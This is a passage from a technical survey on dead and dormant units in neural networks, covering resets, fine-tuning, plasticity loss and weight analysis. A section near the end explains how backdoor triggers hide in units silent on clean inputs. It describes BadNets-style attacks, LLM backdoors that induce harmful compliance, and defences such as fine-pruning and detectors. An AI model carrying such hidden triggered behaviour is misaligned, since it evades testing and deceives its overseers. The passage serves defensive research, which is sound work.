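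None of these three studies chose targets for being silent, and no published search appears to have done so with MLP units. In the closest experiment, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) took 1,850 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia, a website with data on such features, listed as dead. For each one, the researchers worked out which tokens its output promotes or suppresses. They then built 1,450 short sequences from these tokens and had a language model write 150 sentences on the same themes.

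The prompts activated 62% of the features trained on the residual stream and 9.1% of those trained on MLP layers. (The percentages and the published counts imply a total of about 1,730 features, not 1,850.) The short sequences for one feature total about 9,000 tokens, whereas Neuronpedia's usual sample, according to the paper, has 3.2 million. A small set of well-chosen prompts can therefore activate features that a much larger random sample does not.

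Of the previously inactive features that activated, 73% did so on a prompt with only the begin-of-text token and one other token. That second token's position may matter more than its meaning, because most words rarely come first in a text. Testing random tokens in the same position would help show whether this is the case.

We can't infer from this result how many silent MLP units are merely dormant. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained after the language model, and its features can die for reasons that don't apply to MLP units. The low figure for features trained on MLP layers also shows that the result can vary widely between parts of a model.

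For OPT's silent units, the search would have to maximize the pre-activation instead of the output, because the output is zero on nearly every prompt and so provides no gradient. Most of the silent units are in the first half of the network, so the search would need the later layers only to check whether a prompt sounds natural. Thompson and colleagues needed about 200 seconds per run on one graphics processor, so testing a sample of a few hundred units would be practical.

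If the search failed, the unit could still be dormant, since searches also miss inputs for units that do fire. Researchers could measure how often the search misses by running it on units that fired only a few times in the probe, without using the text that activated them. If the search activated 90% of these units but only 5% of the silent ones, most of the silent units would probably be unreachable or much harder to activate than units that fire on ordinary text.

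## Attempts to bring dead units back into use

A dead unit can fire again if its inputs or its weights change enough. Its inputs change when earlier layers keep learning or when the network receives new data. Its weights are harder to change because they receive no gradient while the unit is dead. Researchers have replaced the weights with new random values, deleted the most negative ones, and added training rules that act on the weights directly.

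When a dead unit becomes useful after its old weights are overwritten, the result supports the claim that the unit can be useful with new weights, but not that its old weights already held something useful. The idea that the unit was spare capacity combines both claims, so this kind of revival doesn't prove it.

### What fine-tuning does to a dead unit

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on more specialized data. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights the way the original training did. If a ReLU unit also outputs zero on all the new data, its gradients are all zero and only weight decay can change its weights.

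LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper and very common method, freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + sBA$$

For a layer with $m$ units and $d$ inputs, $B$ is an $m \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times d$ matrix, where $r$ is a small number such as 8. Unit $i$ has its own row $b_i$ in $B$, so its input weights become $w_i + s\,b_iA$, where $s$ is a fixed scale. Standard LoRA starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the correction $s\,b_iA$ is zero at first (*Beyond Zero Initialization*, 2025).

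Write $\delta_i = (g \cdot v_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}'(z_i)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's pre-activation. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = s\,\delta_i\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = s\sum_j \delta_j\, b_j^\top x^\top$$

For a dead unit, $\delta_i$ is zero on every token, so $b_i$ gets no gradient and stays at zero. The matrix $A$ gets no gradient while $B$ is zero, as *ALLoRA* (2024) points out, but it starts to change once the live units' rows of $B$ have moved. This doesn't affect the dead unit, because $b_iA$ is zero whatever $A$ contains. Weight decay can't change the unit's input weights either, since $W$ is frozen and $b_i$ is already zero.

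If $r = 1$, $s = 1$, $A = (1, 0.5)$ and the input is $(1, 2)$, then $Ax = 2$. A live unit with $\delta = 3$ gets a gradient of 6 for its entry in $B$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the entry moves to $-0.06$, and the unit's input weights change by $(-0.06, -0.03)$. The dead example unit from the first section has $\delta = 0$, so its input weights stay at $(0.6, 0.8)$.

The output weights behave differently if LoRA also adapts the matrix that contains them. In the correction to that matrix, the dead unit's column of $A$ starts out random and gets no gradient, while $B$ is trained using the live units' activations. The dead unit's output weights therefore change by a random mixture of the learned columns of $B$. This doesn't affect the model while the unit stays inactive.

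A variant called Init[B] starts with random numbers in $B$ and zeros in $A$. A dead unit's input weights can then move, because $b_i$ isn't zero and the live units change $A$. Suppose the entries in $B$ are 0.5 for the live unit above and $-0.4$ for the dead one. The same training step changes $A$ from zero to $(-0.015, -0.03)$ and the dead unit's weights to $(0.606, 0.812)$. Its pre-activation rises from $-2.8$ to about $-2.77$. With an entry of $+0.4$ it would have fallen, so the direction depends on the random starting values in $B$.

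Under standard LoRA, a dead unit can become active again only if its inputs change. The new data may contain something it responds to, in which case it was only dormant, or the adapted earlier layers may send it different vectors. Consider a unit that has input weights of length 0.5, receives 4,096-entry vectors of length 64, and has a pre-activation that peaks at $-1$. A change of length 2 in the input that produces this peak, about 3% of the input's length, would bring the pre-activation to zero if it pointed exactly along the unit's weights. A change in a random direction would typically have to be 128 long, twice the length of the input. Earlier layers get no gradient through the unit, so they are not trained to revive it.

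If the unit fires on some token, $b_i$ gets a gradient and the unit can learn normally. With SiLU or GELU, $b_i$ gets a tiny gradient even before the unit fires, and Adam may enlarge it. No published study appears to have counted how many dead ReLU units start firing during language model fine-tuning.

### Resetting inactive units in game-playing agents

Much of the research on revival comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards. In 2023, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a score that compares each unit's average activity with that of its layer:

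$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the unit's output on input $x$ and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. The scores in a layer average 1, so they sum to $H$, although the paper says they sum to 1. A unit is "dormant" if its score is at most a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0$, a ReLU unit is dormant only if it outputs zero on every input in the sample. With $\tau = 0.1$, a unit can be dormant even if it fires on one input in a hundred with an output ten times the layer's average. "Low-activity" describes these units better, since many of them fire on ordinary inputs.

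The share of completely silent units rose steadily as DQN, a standard agent, learned to play Atari games. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The share of silent units fell over time when the labels were fixed, but when they reshuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, the share jumped at each reshuffle. An agent's targets also change during training, because they depend on its own estimates. The agent's share of silent units still grew when it learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but fell when the targets were fixed as well. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs.

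ReDo checks the units every 1,000 steps. It gives each low-activity unit new random input weights and sets its output weights to zero, which leaves the network's output unchanged if the unit was silent. The unit can still learn if it fires, because the gradient for its output weights is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)\,g$. Its input weights start to learn once the output weights are nonzero. Random output weights worked less well because they disturbed what the network had already learned.

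DQN's average performance on 17 games collapsed when it made four times as many updates per game step as usual, but not when ReDo was added. ReDo did not improve performance on simulated robot tasks, possibly because the networks were larger than necessary. When the networks were half as wide, the average return on one of these tasks was 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without it, but the margins of error overlap.

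In a separate experiment, Sokar and colleagues permanently removed silent units as they appeared, and the agents performed just as well. Giving such units new weights, however, improved performance. This supports the claim that reset units can be useful and suggests that their old weights weren't, at least for the game the agent was playing. The comparison isn't exact, because the deleted units were completely silent, while most of the ReDo experiments used $\tau = 0.1$ and so also reset units that fired weakly or rarely.

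### Continual resetting over thousands of tasks

A network that trains on many tasks in a row can gradually lose its ability to learn new ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it is different from forgetting old tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks, each with two kinds of object to tell apart. Accuracy reached 88% on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the networks did about as well as a linear model or worse.

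Their method, continual backpropagation, resets a very small number of units throughout training. It gives each unit a utility $u_i$, a running average of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |v_{ik}|$$

A dead unit's utility falls to zero, so the method resets it among the first. As in ReDo, the unit gets random input weights and zero output weights. The zero output weights make its utility zero again, so the method protects it from another reset for a set number of steps to give it time to learn. In one experiment, the method replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512.

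In that experiment, a residual network learned to recognize 100 classes of images, with five new classes added at a time. By the end, its accuracy was 5% below that of a network trained from scratch on all the classes. Continual backpropagation eliminated the gap and left almost no dead units.

Dead units can't fully explain the loss of plasticity. In another experiment, each task rearranged the pixels of the MNIST digits differently. Penalizing large weights reduced the loss of plasticity even though dead units kept accumulating. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, worsened the loss of plasticity without producing more dead units. With Adam, about 60% of the units died and the loss of plasticity was catastrophic. Continual backpropagation also resets live units that contribute little, so its success doesn't show how much the dead ones mattered.

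Dohare and colleagues state that a first-layer unit that dies on these images stays dead forever, because pixel values are never negative. This is certain only if neither the unit's weights nor its bias are positive. For example, if some weights are positive, a new arrangement of the pixels could put bright pixels at those weights and reactivate the unit without changing its weights or bias.

### Which units to reset

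A method that resets units based on recent activity may discard a unit that responds to something rare. The running average in continual backpropagation loses about 63% of its value after 100 silent steps. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) instead compares each unit's current silence with the gaps between its past firings. If a unit fires independently on 1% of inputs, only one gap in a hundred is longer than about 460 inputs. For a unit that fires on 0.01% of inputs, the same limit is about 46,000. The method therefore waits much longer before resetting the unit that fires less often, but it has no record of past gaps for a unit that has never fired.

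*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) resets the units with the smallest gradients in their layer, and reports that such units don't recover on their own. The gradient with respect to a ReLU unit's output is $g \cdot v_i$, which can be large even if the unit is dead. A gradient-based measure can therefore identify dead units only if it uses the gradient with respect to the ReLU's input.

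*PRIME* (2026) resets only units with both low activity and low gradients. In a controller for several cooperating agents, three of the four hidden layers had more low-activity units than low-gradient units throughout training, so selecting units by activity alone would have reset some that were still learning. But the size of this gap depends on the thresholds, which were half of the layer's average for activity and only 8% for gradients. ReLU units that never activate get no gradient, so this argument for keeping a unit's weights applies only to units that still activate.

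In simulated robot tasks, *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) found that its own method and continual backpropagation both kept the share of low-activity units nearly flat over 400 million steps. With Adam alone, the share rose steadily, then faster after 200 to 300 million steps, when performance also declined. That timing is consistent with inactive units harming performance, but some other change in the network could have caused both the faster rise and the decline.

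### Pruning negative weights

*Synaptic Stripping* (Whitaker and Whitley, 2023) deletes some of a dead unit's weights instead of replacing them. After each pass through the training data, the method finds ReLU units that output zero on the whole validation set and removes the most negative 10% of each unit's remaining input weights. For example, a unit with weights $(-0.9, 0.3)$ and no bias has a pre-activation of $-0.3$ on the input $(1, 2)$. Deleting the negative weight raises it to $0.6$, so the unit fires and its remaining weight can learn again.

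One method tries to revive dead units by deleting negative weights, which can't lower a unit's pre-activation if its inputs are never negative. In the largest plain network tested on CIFAR-10, with eight layers of 1,024 units, the method reduced the number of dead units from 6,052 to 248, but accuracy barely changed (54.08% without it and 54.04% with it). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the method raised the same design's accuracy from 20.58% to 21.84%, the largest gain among the plain networks.

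They also tested the method on vision transformers with 10,752 MLP units:

| Dataset | Dead units, ReLU | Dead units, with stripping | Accuracy, ReLU | Accuracy, with stripping | Accuracy, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,511 | 9 | 88.75% | 89.29% | 89.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,051 | 2 | 61.27% | 61.57% | 61.62% |
| SVHN | 2,001 | 4 | 97.08% | 97.37% | 97.35% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 995 | 2 | 38.81% | 38.87% | 38.75% |

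Accuracy rose on all four datasets, but by at most 0.54 points, and each figure is the better of two runs. Accuracy fell slightly in three of the 18 plain networks, so the paper's conclusion that it increased significantly in every experiment is too strong.

It isn't obvious why the method works in a transformer, where inputs can be positive or negative, so deleting a negative weight can lower the pre-activation as well as raise it. Perhaps any large enough change to a dead unit's weights would make it fire on some input. Deleting random weights instead would test this. Part of the problem was also avoidable, since the CIFAR-10 transformer ended up with 1,511 dead units with learning-rate warmup and 2,787 without it.

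Other methods move a dead unit's weights without deleting or replacing them. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) adds a penalty that pushes the units' input weight vectors toward right angles with one another. When a live unit's weight vector turns, the penalty can turn a dead unit's vector too, which may reactivate the dead unit. In a typical transformer layer, which has several times as many units as inputs, the vectors can't all be at right angles to one another.

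*The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) uses ReLU to compute the network's output but replaces its slope with that of a smooth function when computing gradients. This gives dead units a nonzero gradient, and the method revived some of them in two image classifiers. Unlike a reset, which replaces a dead unit's weights, the method adjusts the existing weights to reduce the loss.

### Language models after long training

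The most relevant recent experiment on language models is by Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, 2026). They trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned. All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, the smallest ones first. Three small models trained on a mix of all eight languages also lost plasticity.

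Low-activity units accumulated in some of these models, mostly in a single layer. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in the eighth layer had a score of 0.01 or less, and in the 106-million-parameter model, nearly 80% of the units in the tenth layer did. Judging by the models' sizes, each of these layers is the second-to-last in its model, whereas OPT's silent units are in the first half of the network.

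These units use GELU, so they are near-dead at most. The score is also relative to the layer's mean, so if 95% of a layer's units score 0.01 or less, the other 5% must average about 20 times that mean. A few units becoming much more active could have caused the low scores, without the others becoming any less active. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also measured activity on Vietnamese text, so some of the units may have been active on the languages the model had trained on.

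Low unit activity didn't reliably accompany loss of plasticity. Of the three models the study examined closely, the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, but its share of low-activity units didn't rise after the fifth cycle, even as its learning kept getting worse. The study didn't test whether resetting units would help.

Evidence from fine-tuning is more limited. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) tracked two models with 3 billion parameters, from the Llama and Qwen families, during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The share of "dormant" units rose quickly and continuously, and periodic resets of the model reversed the rise. But the paper counted a unit as dormant if its output varied little between tokens, so even a unit with a large constant output would qualify. Each reset also sharply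 reduced how far the model's parameters had moved. It presumably restored some of the units' weights from before fine-tuning, so the result may be weak evidence about the effect of giving units random new weights.

A language model's old weights, taken as a whole, clearly matter. In *FIRE* (2026), resetting all the weights before further pretraining gave worse results than leaving them alone, even though the model had already lost plasticity. Reinitializing them partially worked better than either. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) also proposes reinitializing weights before fine-tuning. Neither result separates silent units from active ones.

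### Testing whether the old weights were useful

Deleting silent units tests whether a network would have used them again. The networks in Wild and Anderson's masking test, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues' pruning experiment and Sokar and colleagues' work on agents would not have, or at least not enough to affect performance. Cetin and colleagues overwrote the weights of dead units, and their language model's loss barely changed. All four experiments are evidence against the claim that the old weights were useful, but each network kept training on the same kind of data or the same game, so the old weights might still have helped with different data or a different game.

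The old weights are more likely to be valuable when an earlier task returns. In the multilingual experiment, each language lasted 9,537 training steps, so a unit that responds only to Japanese would be silent for nearly 67,000 steps while the model trained on the other seven languages. Continual backpropagation would rank it among the least useful units long before Japanese returned. Resetting this dormant unit would destroy something the model had learned.

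A variant of ReDo comes closest to comparing old weights with random ones. Sokar and colleagues found that rescaling the input weights of low-activity units to the average length of the other units' weights worked about as well as using new random weights. If they rescaled the existing weights, as the description suggests, the directions of the old weight vectors were no better than random ones. However, rescaling can't reactivate a unit whose weighted sum and bias are both negative on every input, so the result mainly concerns units that were still weakly active.

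Synaptic Stripping keeps most of a unit's old weights, but Whitaker and Whitley didn't compare it with random reinitialization, so their results can't show whether those weights were useful.

To test directly whether dead units' input weights are still useful, researchers could raise the units' biases in one copy of a model until each unit fires on, say, 1% of tokens. In a second copy, they would give the same units random input weights of the same length and choose biases that produce the same firing rate. They would set these units' output weights to zero in both copies, so that both start out computing the same function as the original model. If the copy with the old input weights then learned new data faster, those weights must have held something useful. OPT would suit this test well because its units have biases and many of them are silent.

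## Backdoors carried by units that are silent on clean inputs

The best-documented dormant units are in networks that someone has tampered with. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, often by corrupting its training data. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a *trigger*, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a prompt. Inputs without the trigger are *clean inputs*. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, usually the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

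### Why clean tests can miss the unit

If a unit's activation is zero on every clean input, its output weights can have any values without changing the network's output on those inputs. A test on clean data therefore gives the same score whether the unit is harmless, harmful or missing.

The example unit from the first section, with input weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a bias of $-5$, fires on $(4, 4)$ and adds $(1.2, -0.6)$ to the layer's output. If only triggered inputs produce a vector like $(4, 4)$, the unit affects the network's output only when the trigger is present, so testing on more clean data won't reveal its effect.

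### The first observation

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, reported units of this kind in a network that classifies US traffic signs. The network had learned to misclassify any sign that carried the trigger, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. They averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer separately over clean and triggered images, and found three groups of units that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger left the other units' activations unchanged.

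Ordinary validation would not have exposed the backdoors. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored classifiers, and the classifiers' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor.

The traffic-sign units also stayed active after the network was adapted to Swedish signs. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. A network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, was 2.5 points less accurate on triggered signs than on clean ones.

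The adaptation kept the convolutional layers fixed and retrained only the later ones from random starting weights, so this result doesn't show that the units can withstand training. It does suggest that clean data can do little about such units, because the weights leading from a silent unit to the next layer get no gradient. Those weights would have stayed close to their random starting values, so the units could still disrupt the answer when the trigger appeared.

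### Pruning by clean activation

If backdoor units are silent on clean inputs, a defender can try deleting whatever is silent. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested this on three backdoored networks:

- **Face recognition.** A particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify any wearer as one chosen person.
- **Speech recognition.** A noise pattern made the network mistake each spoken digit for the next one.
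- **Traffic signs.** A Post-it note made the network misclassify the sign. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, and the success rate is the relative fall in accuracy.

The defender runs clean validation data through the network and records the average activation of each unit (a whole filter, as in the ResNet-18 experiments) in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes units one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount.

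Liu and colleagues describe three rough phases of pruning. The defender first deletes units that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. The defender then deletes units that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. In the last phase, the defender starts deleting units that are needed for clean inputs, and clean accuracy drops.

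The attack success rate fell sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's units were deleted, depending on the network. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't see this drop, and has to keep deleting units until clean accuracy suffers. When the loss of clean accuracy was limited to about four percentage points, attack success fell from 99% to 0% for the face network, from 77% to 13% for the speech network and from 98% to 35% for the traffic sign network.

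The order of the phases is slightly puzzling. If the idle units and the backdoor units were all at exactly zero on clean data, their average activations would be tied, and the defender would delete them in arbitrary order. Perhaps the backdoor units fired a little on clean inputs, so the defender deleted them after the idle ones. Or the two kinds may have been mixed together in the deletion order, and the backdoor kept working until most of its units were gone. The first explanation would mean that some of these units weren't strictly silent.

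### Adding fine-tuning

A defender could also fine-tune the network on clean data to remove the backdoor, but units that are silent on that data get no gradient. Liu and colleagues therefore developed fine-pruning, which deletes the least active units first and then fine-tunes what is left.

| Network | Attack success, no defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after fine-pruning |
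|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% | 87.3% |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as either step alone on all three networks. It lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and raised it for traffic signs.

The missing-gradient explanation fits the traffic-sign result well, since fine-tuning alone barely weakened that backdoor, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning alone completely removed the face backdoor. Either the units responsible fired on some clean faces and so received a gradient, or the later layers changed enough that the units' unchanged signal no longer determined the output. The paper doesn't investigate which.

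Clean and backdoor behaviour can also share the same units, and later attacks do not confine themselves to dormant ones.

### Choosing units by other criteria

Later defences therefore use other signs of a backdoor. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) introduced adversarial neuron pruning, which looks for units that small changes to the network can switch on. The method multiplies each unit's weights by one number close to 1 and its bias by another, choosing the numbers that most reduce clean accuracy. Backdoored networks failed at smaller changes than a clean network did, and most of their wrong answers were the attacker's chosen label, even though no image contained the trigger.

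A short calculation shows which silent units this test can find. Suppose a ReLU unit has a negative bias $b$ and receives a positive weighted sum $p$ that is too small to make it fire. If both multipliers can differ from 1 by at most $\epsilon$, the unit can be made to fire when

$$(1+\epsilon)\,p > (1-\epsilon)\,|b| \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \epsilon > \frac{|b| - p}{|b| + p}$$

For the example unit, the input $(4, 3)$ gives $p = 4.8$, so a change of just over 2% is enough. The input $(1, 2)$ gives $p = 2.2$ and would require a change of 39%. The test is therefore sensitive to units that some clean input almost activates, whereas a count of silent units does not distinguish them from units that no clean input comes close to activating.

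To repair a network, the method gives each unit a mask between 0 and 1 and adjusts the masks so that the network stays accurate with and without the damaging changes. It then deletes the units with the lowest masks. A few hundred clean images are enough because ResNet-18 has only 4,810 units to mask, compared with 11 million weights. With 500 images, Wu and Wang reduced average attack success over six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, while fine-pruning left it at 21.3%.

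Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, compared the size of filters' weights with the filters' importance. They deleted one filter at a time and measured how much this hurt the clean task and the backdoor. Some filters mattered for only one of the two, some for both and some for neither. Weight decay tends to keep unimportant filters small, but most of the backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to the clean task.

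Their defence uses this mismatch. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate to 4.0%, compared with 14.3% for adversarial neuron pruning and 60.2% for fine-pruning. Fine-pruning also lowered clean accuracy from about 93% to 84%.

Large weights alone don't prove that a silent unit carries a backdoor. A unit that learned something ordinary and died late in training could have them too, since weight decay would have had little time to shrink them.

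### How well the defences hold up

Published results for the same defence differ widely. Fine-pruning against the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 left an attack success rate of 5.3% in Wu and Wang's experiments and 25.3% in those of Li, Jiang and Yi, although both used ResNet-18 and 1% of the clean training data. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. They also found that a defence's effectiveness varies substantially with the test setup.

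The most recent detailed audit is by Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*. They count a backdoor as removed if its success rate falls to 5% or less. Fine-pruning, which deletes the least active units and retrains the rest, was inspired by backdoors like BadNets, and it removed the BadNets backdoor in all 11 runs. But against four other attacks, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related method together succeeded in only one of 69 attempts.

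Even the BadNets result depends on how the attacked network was trained. The same three methods removed the backdoor in all 33 attempts when Xu and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training, but in 15 of 33 when they kept it constant. The experiment doesn't show why. A useful next step would be to count how many backdoor units were silent on clean images under each schedule.

The audit also measured how the defences affected the accuracy of a network with no working backdoor. Fine-pruning reduced it by 1.05 points on average. In a separate setup, accuracy fell by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points with all of it. Fine-pruning evidently deletes some useful units, because it ranks units by activity and continues deleting them after the silent ones are gone. Retraining then has to compensate for the lost units.

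Adversarial neuron pruning lowered such a network's accuracy by 2.5 points. But the number of units to delete was chosen by checking the attack success rate, which a real defender can't do without the trigger. With a rule that doesn't use this information, the drop was 6.4 points.

### Where backdoors sit in language models

Recent studies of language models mostly look for components whose activity changes when a trigger appears. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) do this for MLP layers in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They first search for short token strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. The strings they found looked nothing like the original triggers but worked almost as well. They then compare each unit's average activation on prompts with and without such a string, and greatly reduce the weights of units whose averages differ by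 more than a set amount.

The defense affected about 0.1% of the units. Across five models and four attacks, average attack success fell from 65.2% to 2.9%, while a pruning method designed to make models faster left it at 29.9%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

These results support the idea that a small share of units can be crucial to a backdoor. They aren't evidence about silent units, because the method selects units by how much their activity changes, and many of the selected units are also active on ordinary prompts.

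Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied whether a trigger has its own mechanism or uses one the model already has. They used models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose developers deliberately put harmless triggers in the pretraining data. A sequence of three Latin words makes these models switch from English to French or German.

To find the components involved, they took activations from runs with the real trigger and inserted them into runs with a fake one. They did this separately for each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They also identified the heads that matter when the preceding text is in French or German.

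Between three and six of the ten most important heads in each case were the same, far more than expected by chance. The model detected the trigger within the first quarter of its layers, then acted on it largely through its existing language heads. The evidence is weaker for French, because disabling the shared heads had no significant effect on French text in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

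Two other studies link backdoors to attention. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single heads in the most critical layers reduced attack success by 38% to 60%. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025), the attention patterns of different heads became more alike when a trigger was present.

An attention head can't be silent in the way a ReLU unit can, because it always distributes its attention over some tokens. The three attention studies therefore describe backdoors that work at least partly through components in constant use. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that a few dormant units in current language models were also enough to carry a triggered behaviour. A detector using only the weights flagged 91.4% of altered models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of unaltered ones.

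### What a planted behaviour shows about capacity

Liu and colleagues conclude from the success of backdoors that the attacked networks had spare learning capacity, since they learned an additional behaviour and still did their original task equally well. For example, a digit classifier that learned to change the label of every digit containing the trigger had an average clean error of 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for one trained without the backdoor.

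Adding a backdoor can still reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The traffic-sign network with the three groups of backdoor units classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly, 3.6 percentage points less than the network without a backdoor.

When an attacker corrupts the training data, triggered examples activate the backdoor units and supply a gradient, so the units are not dead during training. They only look dead when only clean data is available. Without the triggered examples, the same units might have stayed idle or learned something useful, so a network's spare capacity needn't be in units that would otherwise have been silent.

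Comparing each backdoored network with a twin trained without the trigger, as Xu and colleagues do for accuracy, could help settle this. If the twin had more idle units, by about the number of backdoor units, the backdoor probably occupied units that would otherwise have been idle. The comparison would have to use total counts, because the same unit rarely has the same role in two training runs.

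Even if an attacker builds a backdoor from units that were previously silent, we can't infer from its success what their old weights contained, just as we can't from a successful reset. The weights could have been noise, remnants of something learned or a detector for a very rare pattern. In each case, changing them would leave the results on clean inputs intact, and the backdoor would be equally likely to succeed.

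## What the weights of silent units do to weight-based analysis

Some researchers analyze a network's weights without running any text through it. This is appealing because the weights determine what the network does on every possible input, while a test on text covers only that text. But the same matrices also contain the weights of silent units, with nothing to mark them as unused.

A dead unit's weights can take almost any values without changing what the network computes. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about networks whose units raise a weighted sum to a fixed power. Such a unit is inactive if all its input weights or all its output weights are zero, and its other weights can then vary freely. A ReLU unit has more freedom, because it can be silent even if none of its weights are zero.

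### A layer with one dead unit

Suppose a layer has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and three ReLU units:

| | Input weights | Bias | Output weights | Highest pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (3, 3) | −10 | (0, 5) | −4 |

Unit 3 never fires, so the layer simply copies its input. A simple way to summarize a layer is to ignore the ReLU and the biases and multiply the output weights by the input weights. For units 1 and 2, this gives the identity matrix, which is correct. Unit 3 changes the result:

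$$\sum_i v_i w_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\15&15\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\15&16\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, this matrix predicts an output of $(1, 31)$, while the layer's real output is $(1, 1)$.

Singular value decomposition can break a weight matrix into separate patterns and give the strength of each, called its singular value. Both singular values are 1 without unit 3, and about 22 and 0.73 with it. The stronger pattern takes roughly the sum of the two inputs and writes it to the second output, which is what unit 3 would do if it fired. Changing unit 3's output weights to $(0, 5000)$ would raise the top singular value above 21,000, but the layer would still copy its input.

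### Methods that add units together

In a real layer, the size of this error depends on how many units are silent and how large their weights are. Suppose 70% of the units are silent, as in some OPT layers, and all the weights point in random directions. If silent and live units have weights of equal size, the silent units contribute 70% of the squared size of the product matrix. If the silent units' input and output weights have both shrunk to half the size of the live units' weights, their share is 13%, and at 5% of the live units' size it is negligible.

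Random weights in silent units have no preferred direction, so they mainly blur the weaker patterns in a matrix. Weights left over from earlier learning can do more harm, because those of several silent units may point the same way and produce a strong pattern that looks meaningful. According to Gerstner and Schütze, Millidge and Black applied singular value decomposition to layer weights in 2022 and often found interpretable directions that didn't correspond to single units. To show that a layer uses such a direction, researchers would have to check that live units contribute to it.

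Some weight matrices don't have this problem. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes the product of the value and output weights in attention heads of CLIP, a model that links images with text. There is no activation function between these weights, so their product cannot include silent MLP units.

Researchers also multiply weights across layers. The product $w_j \cdot v_i$ measures how strongly unit $i$ in one layer would push unit $j$ in a later layer toward firing. If either unit is silent, this connection has no effect on the later layer's output. If 70% of the units in each layer were silent, only 9% of the connections would join two live units.

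Removing silent units would still leave many misleading connections. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and multiplied out its weights into about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and next-token predictions. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

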